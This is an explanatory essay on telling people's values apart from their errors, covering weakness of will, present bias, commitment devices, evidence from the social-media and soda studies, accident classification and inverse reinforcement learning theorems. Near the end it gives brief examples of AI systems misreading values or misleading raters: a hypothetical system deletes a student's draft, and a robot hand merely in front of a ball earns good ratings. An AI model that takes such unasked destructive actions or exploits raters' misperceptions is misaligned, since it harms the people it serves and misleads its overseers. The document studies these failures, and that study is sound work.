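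Richard Holton proposed that weakness of will concerns resolutions rather than judgment. In his account, a resolution is an intention that a person forms to defeat inclinations they expect to have later, and weakness of will is unreasonably revising the resolution because those inclinations have appeared. A review of his book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes this account.

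The two accounts often agree, but not always. Suppose an official resolves at six o'clock to order a town's evacuation at eight. At eight the official looks at the river, decides it seems calmer, and puts the order off. The official now sincerely judges that waiting is best, so the delay is not weakness of will by Davidson's definition. It is by Holton's if reluctance to give the order caused the change of mind. If a gauge upstream had really fallen, revising the resolution would have been sensible. An interviewer who asked the official at nine whether the town should evacuate would hear "no" and might record a factual error. To find the weakness, the interviewer would need to know what the official had resolved at six and what had happened since.

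Holton originally presented his account as what people ordinarily mean by weakness of will. In *What in the world is weakness of will?*, he and Joshua May tested this experimentally and withdrew the claim. They suggest that the ordinary idea is a loose cluster, and that abandoning a resolution and ignoring one's own judgment both affect whether people call something weakness of will. When sorting faults, we can count both, because in each case the person falls short of a standard they set for themselves.

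### Changing one's mind when the day comes

Economists describe much the same behaviour with a model of how people weigh the present against the future. Suppose a task costs 6 today and pays 8 tomorrow, and a person multiplies everything that comes later than today by 0.7. Today, the reward is worth

0.7 × 8 = 5.6,

which is less than 6, so the person declines. But yesterday both the cost and the reward were in the future, and the task was worth

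0.7 × (8 − 6) = 1.4.

A person who wanted yesterday to do a task today may now put it off, even though the task has not changed and the person has learned nothing new. Giving extra weight to whatever is immediate in this way is called present bias.

Impatience alone doesn't produce the reversal. Someone who multiplied payoffs by 0.7 for every day of delay would have valued the task yesterday at

(0.7 × −6) + (0.7 × 0.7 × 8) = −0.28,

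and would have turned it down then as well as today. That person is extremely impatient, but they never disagree with themselves, and we could treat their impatience as part of what they value. The present-biased person is harder to accommodate, because no single set of values fits both of their answers.

People may also misjudge their own bias. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, estimated from an experiment with 1,248 members of an American gym that the members on average weighted later payoffs by 0.55 but expected to weight them by 0.84. A person with those weights would predict that they would do the task, because 0.84 × 8 = 6.72. On the day, the reward would be worth only 0.55 × 8 = 4.4 to them, and they would put the task off. They would have both a weak will and a false belief about themselves, and the false belief would stop them from taking precautions.

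### Why side with the earlier wish?

The arithmetic shows that yesterday's wish and today's wish conflict, but not which one is the mistake. The person may be weak today, or may have been too quick yesterday to volunteer for something unpleasant. Savage was in the same position when he noticed that his two answers to Allais were inconsistent.

One reason to side with the earlier wish is that people often say they side with it themselves. In a 2015 American government survey, 68 per cent of adult smokers said they wanted to stop, but only about 7 per cent had recently managed it. Complaints about phone use are milder. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports that about 40 per cent of participants in its experiment wanted to cut their phone use by more than a fifth, while about 42 per cent didn't want to change it at all. But it is easy to say you want to quit, and smokers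 know which answer is expected in a health survey. Someone who says it may mean only that they would prefer to be the sort of person who didn't enjoy smoking.

Addiction research offers a different reason. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge have argued since the early 1990s that the brain systems for wanting something are partly separate from those for enjoying it. Rats with almost no dopamine will not seek out food, but they still lick their lips when an experimenter puts sugar on their tongues. Boosting dopamine makes rats work harder for a sweet reward without making them seem to like it more. On this theory, repeated drug use sensitises the wanting system, so craving grows while pleasure stays the same or fades. R. J. Lamb and colleagues found something similar in a small 1991 study of men with a history of heroin use, who would press a lever thousands of times for a dose of morphine so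 low that they reported no more effect from it than from a placebo.

If a person craves something that they neither enjoy nor approve of, it is hard to see why the craving should count as one of their values. But this argument covers far fewer cases than present bias does. Most people who eat a second dessert against their better judgment enjoy it. People also value things they don't enjoy, such as finishing a marathon, so a lack of pleasure doesn't by itself show that a desire is a malfunction.

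The objection that the present wish may also be a value is therefore serious. A person planning tomorrow doesn't yet feel tomorrow's tiredness and may give it too little weight. Someone who plans every evening to study the next, but always has dinner with friends instead, could be weak-willed, or could have plans that reflect what their parents wanted for them. Yao (2017), in *Strong-willed Akrasia*, argues that people can even show strength of will in acting against their best judgment, so we can't assume that whatever overrides a judgment is weakness. The economists Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2019), in *Regressive Sin Taxes, with an Application to the Optimal Soda Tax*, treat present focus as a bias but note that a policymaker could also give some weight to the "in-the-moment self".

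The procrastinating official is an easier case than the student. The wish to put off a phone call lasted one evening, the official would have disowned it the next morning, and it was trivial compared with what was at stake. The more a wish shares these features, the safer it is to call it an error. A wish that comes back every evening for ten years starts to look like something the person cares about.

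### What people will pay to bind themselves

Someone who knows that they are present-biased can remove the tempting option in advance or attach a penalty to it. The day before, the person with the task could give a friend a deposit of 0.5, which the friend keeps if the task isn't done. Doing the task now is then worth 5.6 − 6 = −0.4 and not doing it is worth −0.5, so the person does it. Economists call arrangements like this commitment devices. Their use has seemed the best evidence that a weak will is a fault by the person's own standards, because someone without this problem would gain nothing by restricting their later choices.

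A commitment device can easily go wrong, though. Suppose the person thinks their weight on later payoffs is 0.7 when it is really 0.55. They expect the deposit of 0.5 to be enough, but on the day they value doing the task at 4.4 − 6 = −1.6. That is worse than losing the deposit, so they skip the task and lose the 0.5. In *When Commitment Fails* (2019), the economist Anett John offered people on low incomes a savings account with regular instalments and a penalty for missing them, and let them choose the size of both. Average savings rose a great deal, but 55 per cent of the clients defaulted and lost money, possibly because they had chosen penalties too small to make them keep saving.

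Carrera and colleagues found a more basic problem. They offered gym members a choice between $80 with no conditions and $80 only if they visited the gym at least a set number of times in the next four weeks. The second offer can never pay more, so people should choose it only if they want the pressure. Sixty-four per cent chose it when the target was 8 visits, 49 per cent when it was 12 and 32 per cent when it was 16. This would normally count as strong evidence that many people know they are weak-willed.

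But the researchers also offered members $80 if they went to the gym fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27 and 34 per cent accepted, although presumably few gym members struggle with a temptation to exercise. According to a later version of the study, about half of the people who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less. Carrera and colleagues think that many of them misjudged the value of the offers, and found little sign that members had just confused the two kinds of contract. Whether people accepted a contract was almost unrelated to other measures of their self-control problems. When the researchers told some members how often they had really been to the gym and warned them that people overestimate this, fewer of them accepted contracts to go more.

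The members may still have had self-control problems, and the same experiment included a subtler measure of these. Someone who expects to make 8 visits should value an extra dollar per visit at about $8. If they would give up more than that to get it, they presumably want the incentive to change their behaviour. By this measure, members on average valued an extra visit by their future selves at between $1.78 and $3.00, on top of the payment. So on average they wanted to go more often than they expected to. But we can't infer from a signed contract that a particular person is weak-willed, just as we couldn't infer from a single lottery that they were Allais's kind of chooser.

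### Estimating the share of social media use

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tried to estimate how much of people's social media use weakness of will explains. They used the experiment mentioned above, which they first described in an earlier paper with nearly the same title, *Digital Addiction* (2021). In the spring of 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults and recorded how long each spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones. The average was 153 minutes a day.

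They then made two changes, each for a random part of the sample. For three weeks, one group earned $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use. The other group received an app that let them set a daily time limit for any program on their phone. A new limit took effect the next day, and most people could not easily override it at once. The limits were optional, but 78 per cent of the group set limits that restricted their use and kept them in place until the end of the experiment.

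The estimate combines the results in three steps. The payment shows how easily people give up time on these apps. It reduced use by 55.9 minutes a day, so if the response is proportional, the payment needed to remove a full hour a day would be

2.50 ÷ (55.9 / 60) = $2.68 per hour.

The limits show how much less people use when they decide in advance. In the first three weeks, access to limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day. A charge that had the same effect would be

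2.68 × (24.3 / 60) = $1.09 per hour,

and the researchers treat this as the strength of the temptation, meaning the extra pull that the apps have at the moment of use.

The last step allows for habit. The people who had been paid to cut back went on using the apps less after the payments stopped, by 19 minutes a day in the next three weeks and 12 in the three weeks after that. From this the researchers infer that an extra minute a day in one three-week period leads to about 0.34 extra minutes in the next, 0.10 in the one after, and so on, or roughly 0.49 in all. If temptation disappeared for good, use would therefore fall by the original 24.3 minutes plus 0.49 of the whole long-run fall, T:

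T = 24.3 + 0.49T,

which gives about 48 minutes a day, or 31 per cent of use.

Only about half of this figure comes directly from what people did with the limits. The rest depends on the model of habit, which is open to some doubt. If habits weaken as people use their phones less, the effect of the limits should have grown over the twelve weeks, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have lost some motivation to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to limits than to prices. A cautious reader might therefore prefer the average reduction of 16 per cent that they observed over the whole period.

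The researchers also assume that the limits removed all of the temptation. They call this assumption conservative because, if the limits removed only half of it, the true temptation would be twice as strong. But the survey guided participants to set limits that matched the screen time they had just described as ideal, and some may have complied partly to please the researchers. The researchers reply that their participants kept using limits for weeks, unlike the gym members, who made a single choice about an unfamiliar contract. Participants who used the limits also tended to show other signs of wanting to cut back.

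The result depends on the assumption that what people want the day before is what they really want. In the model, an hour on Instagram is worth whatever the person would have valued it at in advance, and any additional desire when the phone is in their hand counts as temptation. Someone who sets a limit in the morning and then has a miserable day might have a good reason to want another half hour, but the model would count that half hour as a loss of self-control. The evidence on well-being doesn't settle whether the assumption is right. People in both groups were less likely to say they had lost sleep or used their phones mindlessly, and those who were paid reported slightly better well-being overall, mostly because they could concentrate better. Neither group was significantly happier or less anxious.

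The effect also varies widely between people. In their later brief, the researchers estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. Even a large amount of time can involve a small loss, and they put the cost to the average participant at about 22 cents a day, because people placed little value on the minutes they gave up.

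### Estimating the share of soda purchases

Instead of changing people's behaviour, the soda study by Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky compared people who seemed likely to make mistakes about sugary drinks with people who didn't, to estimate what the first group would have bought if they had been more like the second.

The researchers had data on the grocery purchases of a large panel of American households, and surveyed about 18,000 of them. The survey asked 28 questions about nutrition, such as which kind of yogurt has the least sugar. The average person got about 70 per cent right, while the 24 dietitians and nutritionists in the sample averaged 92 per cent. To measure self-control, the survey asked how strongly people agreed that "I drink soda pop or other sugar-sweetened beverages more often than I should." It also asked how much they liked the taste of various drinks, leaving health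 aside, and how important staying healthy was to them.

The researchers then used regression, a statistical method, to estimate how purchases vary with each of these answers when the others stay the same. Among households with similar tastes, concern for health, income, education and so on, those with less nutrition knowledge or less self-control bought more sugary drinks. The researchers then calculated what each household would have bought with a dietitian's score and an answer of "not at all" to the question about drinking too much, with its tastes and everything else unchanged. This calculation applies the correction test, using the dietitian's score to correct for factual error and the "not at all" answer to correct for weakness of will.

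Predicted purchases were 31 per cent lower than actual purchases, or 37 per cent lower when the researchers used what people said they drank instead of what the household bought. The reduction was 37 to 48 per cent for households with incomes below $10,000 and 27 to 32 per cent for those above $100,000. The 31 per cent figure matches the one for social media only by coincidence. The soda figure combines the effects of ignorance and weak will, and nothing suggests that 31 per cent is the normal share of error in human behaviour.

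The result depends on the assumption that, among people who give the same answers about taste and health, those with less knowledge and self-control don't like soda more. Allcott and colleagues call this the key weakness of their approach. Two neighbours might both rate their liking for soda at 8 out of 10 and the importance of health at 9, while one knows much more about nutrition and buys much less soda. The method would attribute the difference in purchases to knowledge. But two people who answer 8 may not like soda equally, and the neighbour who knows less may never have read about sugar because they care less about their health than they said in the survey. In that case their ignorance comes partly from their values, as it did for the official who left the engineers' report unopened.

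Another problem with the self-control question is that it mentions the behaviour it is supposed to explain. People who drink a lot of soda have more reason to say that they drink too much of it, whatever the cause. The researchers acknowledge that some respondents who say so may be content with what they drink, all things considered, and mean only that they wish their circumstances were different. When the researchers left the question out, the link between knowledge and purchases became stronger, because the measures of knowledge and self-control overlap.

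Teaching people about nutrition in an experiment would test the part due to ignorance more directly. Such experiments have generally had limited effects on what people buy. That might be because knowledge matters less than the soda study implies, or because the lessons were incomplete and people forgot them. Allcott, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?*, used the same measure of bias in an experiment with health labels, and said that the measure required "strong assumptions". They found that the labels put people off sugary drinks, but had less effect on those whom the measure classed as more biased. Perhaps people who pay little attention to their health also pay little attention to labels. But we would also expect this result if some of the supposedly biased people just liked soda.

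The same three economists stress in *Should We Tax Sugar-Sweetened Beverages?* (2019) that drinking something unhealthy needn't be an error, since a person may know the risks and reasonably decide that the pleasure is worth it. Their hypothetical well-informed and self-controlled households would still buy 69 per cent as much soda, and they estimate that each ounce costs other people about 0.85 cents in medical bills, mostly through shared insurance. Few people think about this cost when they buy a drink, and a dietitian's knowledge doesn't include the figure. Some would presumably drink less if they knew it, and others wouldn't care.

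### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The official who sent the order to the wrong district had no conflicting wish. Psychologists have studied errors like this mainly to prevent accidents. Donald Norman, in *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981), defined a slip as an action the person didn't intend, and distinguished it from a mistake, in which the person does what they intended but the intention was wrong. Many slips happen when a familiar routine takes over, as when someone sets out for the shops on a Saturday and finds themselves driving to work.

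James Reason developed the distinction in *Human Error* (1990). He used "slip" for failures of attention, like picking the wrong district from a list, and "lapse" for failures of memory, like forgetting to send the order at nine. Both are failures to carry out a plan that may have been good. A mistake is a fault in the plan itself, so it covers what this classification calls factual and reasoning errors. His remaining category, the violation, is a deliberate departure from a rule or practice that is supposed to keep an activity safe. Violations don't include sabotage, because the person who breaks the rule doesn't intend to cause an accident.

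Slips and lapses are the clearest cases of faults unrelated to values. The careless official would be horrified to see the wrong address on the screen and would correct it at once. The official had only one wish all along, so we don't need a theory to decide which wish to respect.

Violations are much less clear. Suppose the rules require a colleague to check the address before an evacuation order goes out, and our official skips the check. This saves the official trouble worth 0.5 units but adds five percentage points to the chance that the order goes to the wrong place. Such an error would cause the residents the same expected loss of 20 as before, so the check is worth 0.05 × 20 = 1 to them. An official who gave their losses full weight would carry out the check, while one who gave them a fifth of that weight would value it at only 0.2 and skip it. An official who gave their losses full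 weight but wrongly believed that the check prevented only one error per hundred orders would also skip it, because 0.01 × 20 is also 0.2.

When the order then goes to the wrong district, an investigator will find a slip in the address and an earlier, deliberate decision to remove the check against such slips. Only the decision could be evidence about the official's values, and whether it is depends on what the official believed about the check. People also break rules because they are tired, because everyone else does, or because they couldn't finish the job otherwise. In the last case, the fault may lie with whoever wrote the rules.

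Some evidence suggests that violations and errors differ in who commits them, as well as in theory. In 1990, Reason and colleagues asked 520 drivers how often they did various things while driving. Drivers who reported one kind of deliberate violation, such as speeding or driving too close to the car in front, tended to report others, and the same was true of unintended errors. Men reported more violations than women, and reported violations declined with age, but errors did not decline in the same way. Differences in skill and attention can't easily explain that pattern, but it needn't reflect differences in concern for others either, since young men may simply be overconfident.

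Aviation has some of the best records for counting the causes of accidents. In *Human Error and General Aviation Accidents* (2005), Douglas Wiegmann, Scott Shappell and colleagues had pilots classify the errors in more than 14,000 accidents involving American private and other small aircraft over about a decade from 1990. Nearly 80 per cent of the accidents involved what the researchers called a skill-based error, about 30 per cent a poor decision, about 14 per cent a violation and about 6 per cent an error of perception. The total exceeds 100 per cent because one accident can involve several kinds of error.

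Values may have played a part in more than 14 per cent of these accidents, because skill-based errors include poor flying technique as well as slips and lapses, and a pilot's technique may be poor because they didn't bother to practise. The records leave out all the flights on which a pilot broke a rule and landed safely, so we can't use them to work out how common violations are. Among the recorded accidents, though, violations were much more common in fatal ones than in others. A typical example is a pilot who carries on into cloud with no training in flying by instruments.

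Even so, this is weak evidence of indifference to other people, because a pilot who flies into cloud also risks their own life. Overconfidence is a more natural explanation. The same defence doesn't apply to the official who skipped the check, because their office was on high ground and they weren't risking their own life.

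## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from errors

Suppose we know only what two officials did. One gives the residents' losses their full weight of 100 but believes that the probability of a flood is 0.05. The other has the right probability, 0.2, but puts the losses at 25. The expected loss from staying is the same for both,

0.05 × 100 = 0.2 × 25 = 5,

so neither will evacuate the town at a cost of 10. Both would evacuate at a cost of 4, and both would refuse at 6. If the misinformed official always divides the true danger by four, and the callous official always divides the residents' losses by four, we could watch them for years without seeing them disagree. Yet an accurate forecast would change what the misinformed official does, whereas the callous official already has one.

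### Beliefs and values in the same product

The two officials look alike because their choices depend on probability multiplied by value, and dividing the probability by four has the same effect as dividing the value by four. A bet might seem to separate them. Suppose someone offers to sell each official's office a bet that pays 1 unit if the river floods. The residents' losses don't affect what the bet is worth, so the misinformed official should pay up to 0.05 for it and the callous official up to 0.2.

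But this works only if money is worth the same whether or not the town floods, and an office might need money much more after a flood. If the misinformed official expects each unit to be worth four times as much after a flood as it is today, the bet is worth 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 to them, and they will pay the same as the callous official.

Economists call utility state-dependent when the value of an outcome depends on which state of the world occurs. Edi Karni and, separately, Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane studied how this affects the usual method of inferring beliefs from choices. Once we allow for state-dependent utility, infinitely many combinations of beliefs and values fit the same choices.

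Schervish and his colleagues illustrated the problem with currencies. In a simplified version of their example, a dollar will be worth either 100 yen or 200 yen at the end of the year. A trader is indifferent between a ticket that pays a dollar if the rate is 100 yen and a ticket that pays a dollar if the rate is 200 yen. If a dollar has the same value to the trader at either rate, the trader must think the two rates equally likely. But the first ticket's dollar is also 100 yen, and the second's is 200 yen. If a yen has the same value to the trader at either rate, the trader must think the 100-yen rate twice as likely as the other, with a probability of two-thirds. The trader's indifference is consistent with both combinations of beliefs and values.

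Savage's version of expected utility theory derives a single set of probabilities from a person's choices by assuming that each consequence is worth the same in every state. *Subjectively Expected State-Independent Utility on State-Dependent Consequence Domains* (1997) objects that this assumption makes no sense when there is a risk of death or serious injury, as there is in a flood. It proposes to recover beliefs and values from what people would choose if the states had specified probabilities. For example, we could ask our two officials what they would do if they knew the probability of a flood was 0.2. The misinformed official would evacuate and the callous one would not. This question is a hypothetical version of the correction test, and it helps only if we can trust the officials' answers about an imaginary case.

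### Any values can fit any behaviour

These decision theorists still assumed that people maximise expected utility. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could learn about someone who might be irrational in unknown ways. They assumed that the observer already knows the person's whole policy, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation, so further observation would add nothing.

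They describe the person with two parts. The reward function, R, gives every action in every situation a score between −1 and 1, and stands for the person's values. The planner, p, is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, including all biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function are compatible with a policy π if the planner produces exactly that policy when given that reward function:

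p(R) = π.

The natural way to model the official who kept putting off the evacuation order would be to combine a reward function that gives full weight to the residents with a planner that avoids unpleasant phone calls.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner turns R into π. One such planner, p, produces π whatever reward function it receives, so p(R) = π for every R. We could therefore say that the official's only desire is to paint the town hall green, and that their planner turns this desire into everything they actually do. That description predicts the official's behaviour perfectly, so no observation can count against it.

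Other ambiguities in inferring rewards are less serious. Doubling every reward, for instance, doesn't change which action is best. Some ambiguities disappear if the observer can watch a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. More observation can't resolve the ambiguity between values and errors, because it remains even when the observer already knows what the person would do in every environment.

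This ambiguity matters for an AI system that is trying to give people what they want. The system's regret is the difference between the reward it could have obtained for the person and the reward it did obtain. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever the system does, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible regret. Behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function, so the system can't rule out that one. They also consider a person who buys something after seeing a manipulative advertisement. The purchase is consistent both with the person wanting the product and with the advertisement overriding what they wanted.

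They describe their theorem as an instance of Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is a little loose, because Hume was writing about what people ought to do, whereas what the official wants is a fact about the official, even if we can't infer it from the official's behaviour.

### Why preferring simple explanations doesn't help

Infinitely many theories fit any set of observations, and scientists usually prefer the simpler ones, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this rule does not eliminate a planner that ignores its reward function, even though such a planner looks contrived. They measure the complexity of something by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, a measure called Kolmogorov complexity. By this measure, three absurd accounts of a person are among the simplest that fit the person's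 behaviour.

| Planner | Reward function | What this implies about the official |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: produces the same behaviour whatever the rewards | Zero for everything | The official wants nothing and just behaves this way |
| Greedy: takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the official does, 0 for anything else | The official never makes a mistake, and wanted the order to go to the wrong district |
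| Anti-greedy: takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the official does, 0 for anything else | The official always does what they least want to do |

We can write each of these absurd accounts as a description of the official's behaviour plus a few extra lines of code. No compatible account can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour, because running its planner on its reward function reproduces the behaviour. Suppose that description takes a million bits, and the extra code needed to get from behaviour to account or back never takes more than 200. Then each absurd account takes at most 1,000,200 bits, and even the most insightful account takes at least 999,800.

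A further problem remains even if we somehow exclude all three. Suppose we have found the right planner and reward function for the official who cares about the residents and keeps putting off the order. We can reverse the sign of every reward, and replace the planner with one that reverses the sign of any reward function before using it. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour stays the same. In this new account, the official wants the residents to drown but plans so perversely that they nearly always try to protect the residents. The account is about as simple as the right one, so we can't use a preference for simplicity to determine whether the official cares about the residents or wants them to drown.

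Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help much. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that similar results hold if the measure also counts how long the programs take to run. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the accounts in the table, but an account that used one of them in some situations and another in the rest could still meet the requirement.

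### What the theorem leaves open

The results about simplicity require a reasonable programming language, meaning one that can briefly express steps such as "reverse the sign" or "pick the largest". In a language designed to express the right account of the official in a single character, that account would be the simplest.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the right account is more complex than the absurd ones. A proof would require a precise definition of a "reasonable" account, and anyone who could give one would probably have solved the problem already. Armstrong and Mindermann give three arguments for the conjecture.

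A reasonable account of a person's values and errors contains a great deal of detail. If irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, the account has to include how strong the effect is, for whom, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. But much of this detail is already in the behaviour, so the absurd accounts have to include it too.

They also conclude that a reasonable account needs information that the behaviour doesn't contain. People disagree about what is rational, as Slovic and Tversky found with Allais's problem. In a 1984 study, Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People even give different answers about their own values when the order of the questions changes. So anyone who divides the official's conduct into values and errors is adding something from their own culture and history.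 This is the best of the three arguments, though some of the people who disagree or change their answers may just be judging badly.

The last argument is that people have looked for a simple rule for thousands of years and haven't found one. That is some evidence that the rule would be complicated, but many things that took people thousands of years to find turned out to be simple.

The conjecture is also open to doubt. A complete list of everything that has happened fits the evidence as well as the laws of physics do, but we reject the list because the laws and some starting conditions are far shorter. Similarly, if people's behaviour comes from goals and an imperfect planning process in their brains, the shortest description of that behaviour might include those goals and that process, in which case the right account would be about as short as any other.

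Even so, the absurd accounts would be only a few lines longer, and the account with reversed signs would be about the same length. A few lines can matter, because the usual way of turning simplicity into probability makes a theory half as likely for each extra bit. But choosing a different programming language could make either the right account or its reverse slightly shorter, so a small difference in length seems a poor basis for deciding whether an official wants people to drown.

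### Allowing for particular mistakes

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer what people want from what they do, have always made assumptions about how people plan. They traditionally assume that people choose the best action apart from some random error. This assumption gives a definite but probably wrong answer for someone who smokes every day and wishes they could stop, because every cigarette counts as more evidence that they want to smoke.

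*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a model that allows for two systematic faults, false beliefs and present bias, as well as random error. The model infers these faults and a person's preferences together from the person's walks around a small grid of streets with places to eat.

In one case, a woman called Alice sets off along the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way, and goes in, although another branch is nearer to where she started. She should have gone to the nearer branch if she wanted a doughnut, or kept walking if she wanted the café.

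To see how temptation could explain this, suppose that a doughnut is worth 6 to Alice when she arrives and −4 one step later, while the café is worth 6 one step after she arrives. She divides anything that is d steps away by 1 + d. The nearer doughnut shop is 3 steps away, the other is 4 and the café is 6. When she sets off, the nearer doughnut shop is worth

6/4 − 4/5 = 0.70,

and the café is worth 6/8 = 0.75, so she heads for the café. Three steps later she is next to the second doughnut shop, which is now worth

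6/2 − 4/3 = 1.67,

while the café is worth only 6/5 = 1.20. She goes in for a doughnut, even though the café would have been better for her overall.

The model calculates how likely each of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and random error would be to produce that walk. It then uses Bayes' rule to find how probable each combination is, given the walk. The temptation explanation works only if Alice likes the café enough to set out for it but not enough to walk past the doughnuts. With these numbers, the café has to be worth between 5.6 and 8.3.

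Alice might also not have known that the nearer branch was open, or might have preferred the other one. Evans and colleagues showed people a walk like hers without saying what the walker knew or liked, and the participants suggested explanations like these more often than temptation. These also scored higher in the model, partly because temptation requires a narrow range of preferences. But when 120 other people saw walks in which the walker knew all the facts and had chosen the café before, they rated temptation the most plausible explanation for a walk like Alice's.

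In the last experiment, a walker chose doughnuts twice and the café once, taking a longer route to the café that avoided the doughnut shop. Judged by the number of visits alone, the walker seems to prefer doughnuts. The model gave a 59 per cent probability that the walker preferred the café, and 54 per cent of 50 human participants thought so. Both figures are close to 50 per cent, so the experiment mostly shows that the model and the participants were about equally unsure. Nobody could check the answers, because the walker was imaginary. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the field needs a better standard than human judgment.

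The problem in the theorem doesn't arise in this model because the model includes only a hand-picked list of planners. Every planner on the list either tends towards what the person values or, at worst, chooses at random, so the list excludes planners that systematically seek out what the person hates.

### Learning the mistakes from data

An AI system can misjudge what a person values if its list of possible mistakes is incomplete. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a hypothetical graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work. But a system that allowed for no mistake except impatience might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

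Shah and his colleagues tried to learn the planner from examples of behaviour instead of choosing it in advance. They still had to assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. That wasn't enough, because reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged. They therefore tried two additional assumptions: that the person is nearly rational, and that the observer already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

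They tested this on simulated people moving around grids of 14 by 14 squares, some of which carried rewards or penalties. The 12 kinds of simulated person were a rational one, five with different biases, and versions of all six who also made random errors. For each kind, a neural network inferred the rewards from 8,000 examples. The researchers then measured how much of the available reward a perfect planner would obtain using the inferred rewards.

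On average, assuming perfect rationality obtained 67 per cent of the available reward, and assuming rationality with random error obtained 80 per cent. Learning the planner did better, obtaining about 90 per cent when some of the rewards were known and about 86 per cent when the network started from a rational planner. But the network was not very good at planning. When the simulated person was fully rational, the two learning methods obtained 86.9 and 86.2 per cent, compared with 98.1 per cent for an exact calculation. Shah and colleagues concluded that the network lost more by planning inexactly than it gained by learning the biases.

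The exact calculation, which assumed that the person was rational, still obtained 96 per cent or more for people who gave in to temptation or misjudged probabilities. But it obtained only 9 per cent for an otherwise rational person who made random errors. In these simple grids, systematic biases often damaged the inference less than unexpected random errors did.

The researchers also tried learning without starting from a rational planner. The network obtained less than 3 per cent of the available reward, so it had learned almost nothing about what the simulated people wanted. Yet it was better at predicting what they would do. It correctly predicted 72 per cent of a rational person's moves on new grids, compared with 64 per cent for a network that had started from a rational planner. We would expect this from the theorem, since a planner and reward function can predict behaviour very well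 even when the reward function is nothing like the right one.

A mistake can even make someone's values easier to infer if we know what kind of mistake it is. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of someone who could reach either of two prizes only by passing a dangerous hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever prize they prefer, so we can't infer their preference from what they do. If the person is over-optimistic, they risk passing the hole to get the prize they want more, and we can see which one it is.

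### What each assumption makes possible

More recent research has examined which assumptions let us infer beliefs or values from choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses a study in which researchers inferred professional tennis players' beliefs from where they served. They could do this because they assumed that a player wants to win the game, and scored a win as 1 and a loss as 0. If we instead assume that people's beliefs are accurate, we can learn about their values from their choices, given some further restrictions. For our two officials, we can't assume that we know their values or that their beliefs are accurate.

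Values are also hard to infer when people decide how much to find out. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) models people who rationally limit their attention because paying attention takes effort. Its method produces a set of possible values and levels of effort rather than a single answer. An official who doesn't open a report on the river may find reports very tiring or may care little about the residents, and a method like this would leave both possibilities open.

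People also make mistakes because they are still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers an observer who watches someone gradually get better at a task. The observer can infer the rewards with a guaranteed degree of accuracy if the learner improves in certain ways, but the paper proves that no such guarantee is possible in other cases.

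*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) is more optimistic, because people's values are connected. If Miriam gets a flu shot, we can infer that she wants to be vaccinated and therefore that she wants to avoid flu. An AI system could use similar reasoning to infer how people feel about a catastrophe nobody has faced. But this assumes that people choose sensible means to their ends, and the inference about Miriam would fail if she had the shot only because her employer insisted.

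*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the approach of Evans and his colleagues to language models playing games over several rounds. It estimates the models' preferences together with how they turn those preferences into choices, so uncertainty about the decision-making also makes the estimated preferences less certain.

### When people misjudge what an AI system did

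Developers train many AI systems on people's ratings of the systems' behaviour, and those ratings can be wrong because the person misunderstood what the system did. In an early experiment, an AI system was supposed to make a simulated robot hand grasp a ball. People watching on video sometimes rated it well when the hand was only in front of the ball. If we took those ratings literally, we would conclude that people wanted the hand to be in front of the ball.

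Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose attributing the rating to what the person thought had happened. They assume that someone who evaluates an AI system thinks in terms of features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball, and that the rating is

Σ (how much of the feature the evaluator believes is present) × (how much the evaluator values it), summed over the features.

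As with the officials, the result depends on beliefs multiplied by values. In one of their examples, an evaluator rates four pieces of code and misses a security hole in one of them. Because the evaluator never believes that any of the code has a hole, the ratings contain no information about how they value security holes. A reward function that gives holes a positive value fits the ratings as well as one that gives them a negative value.

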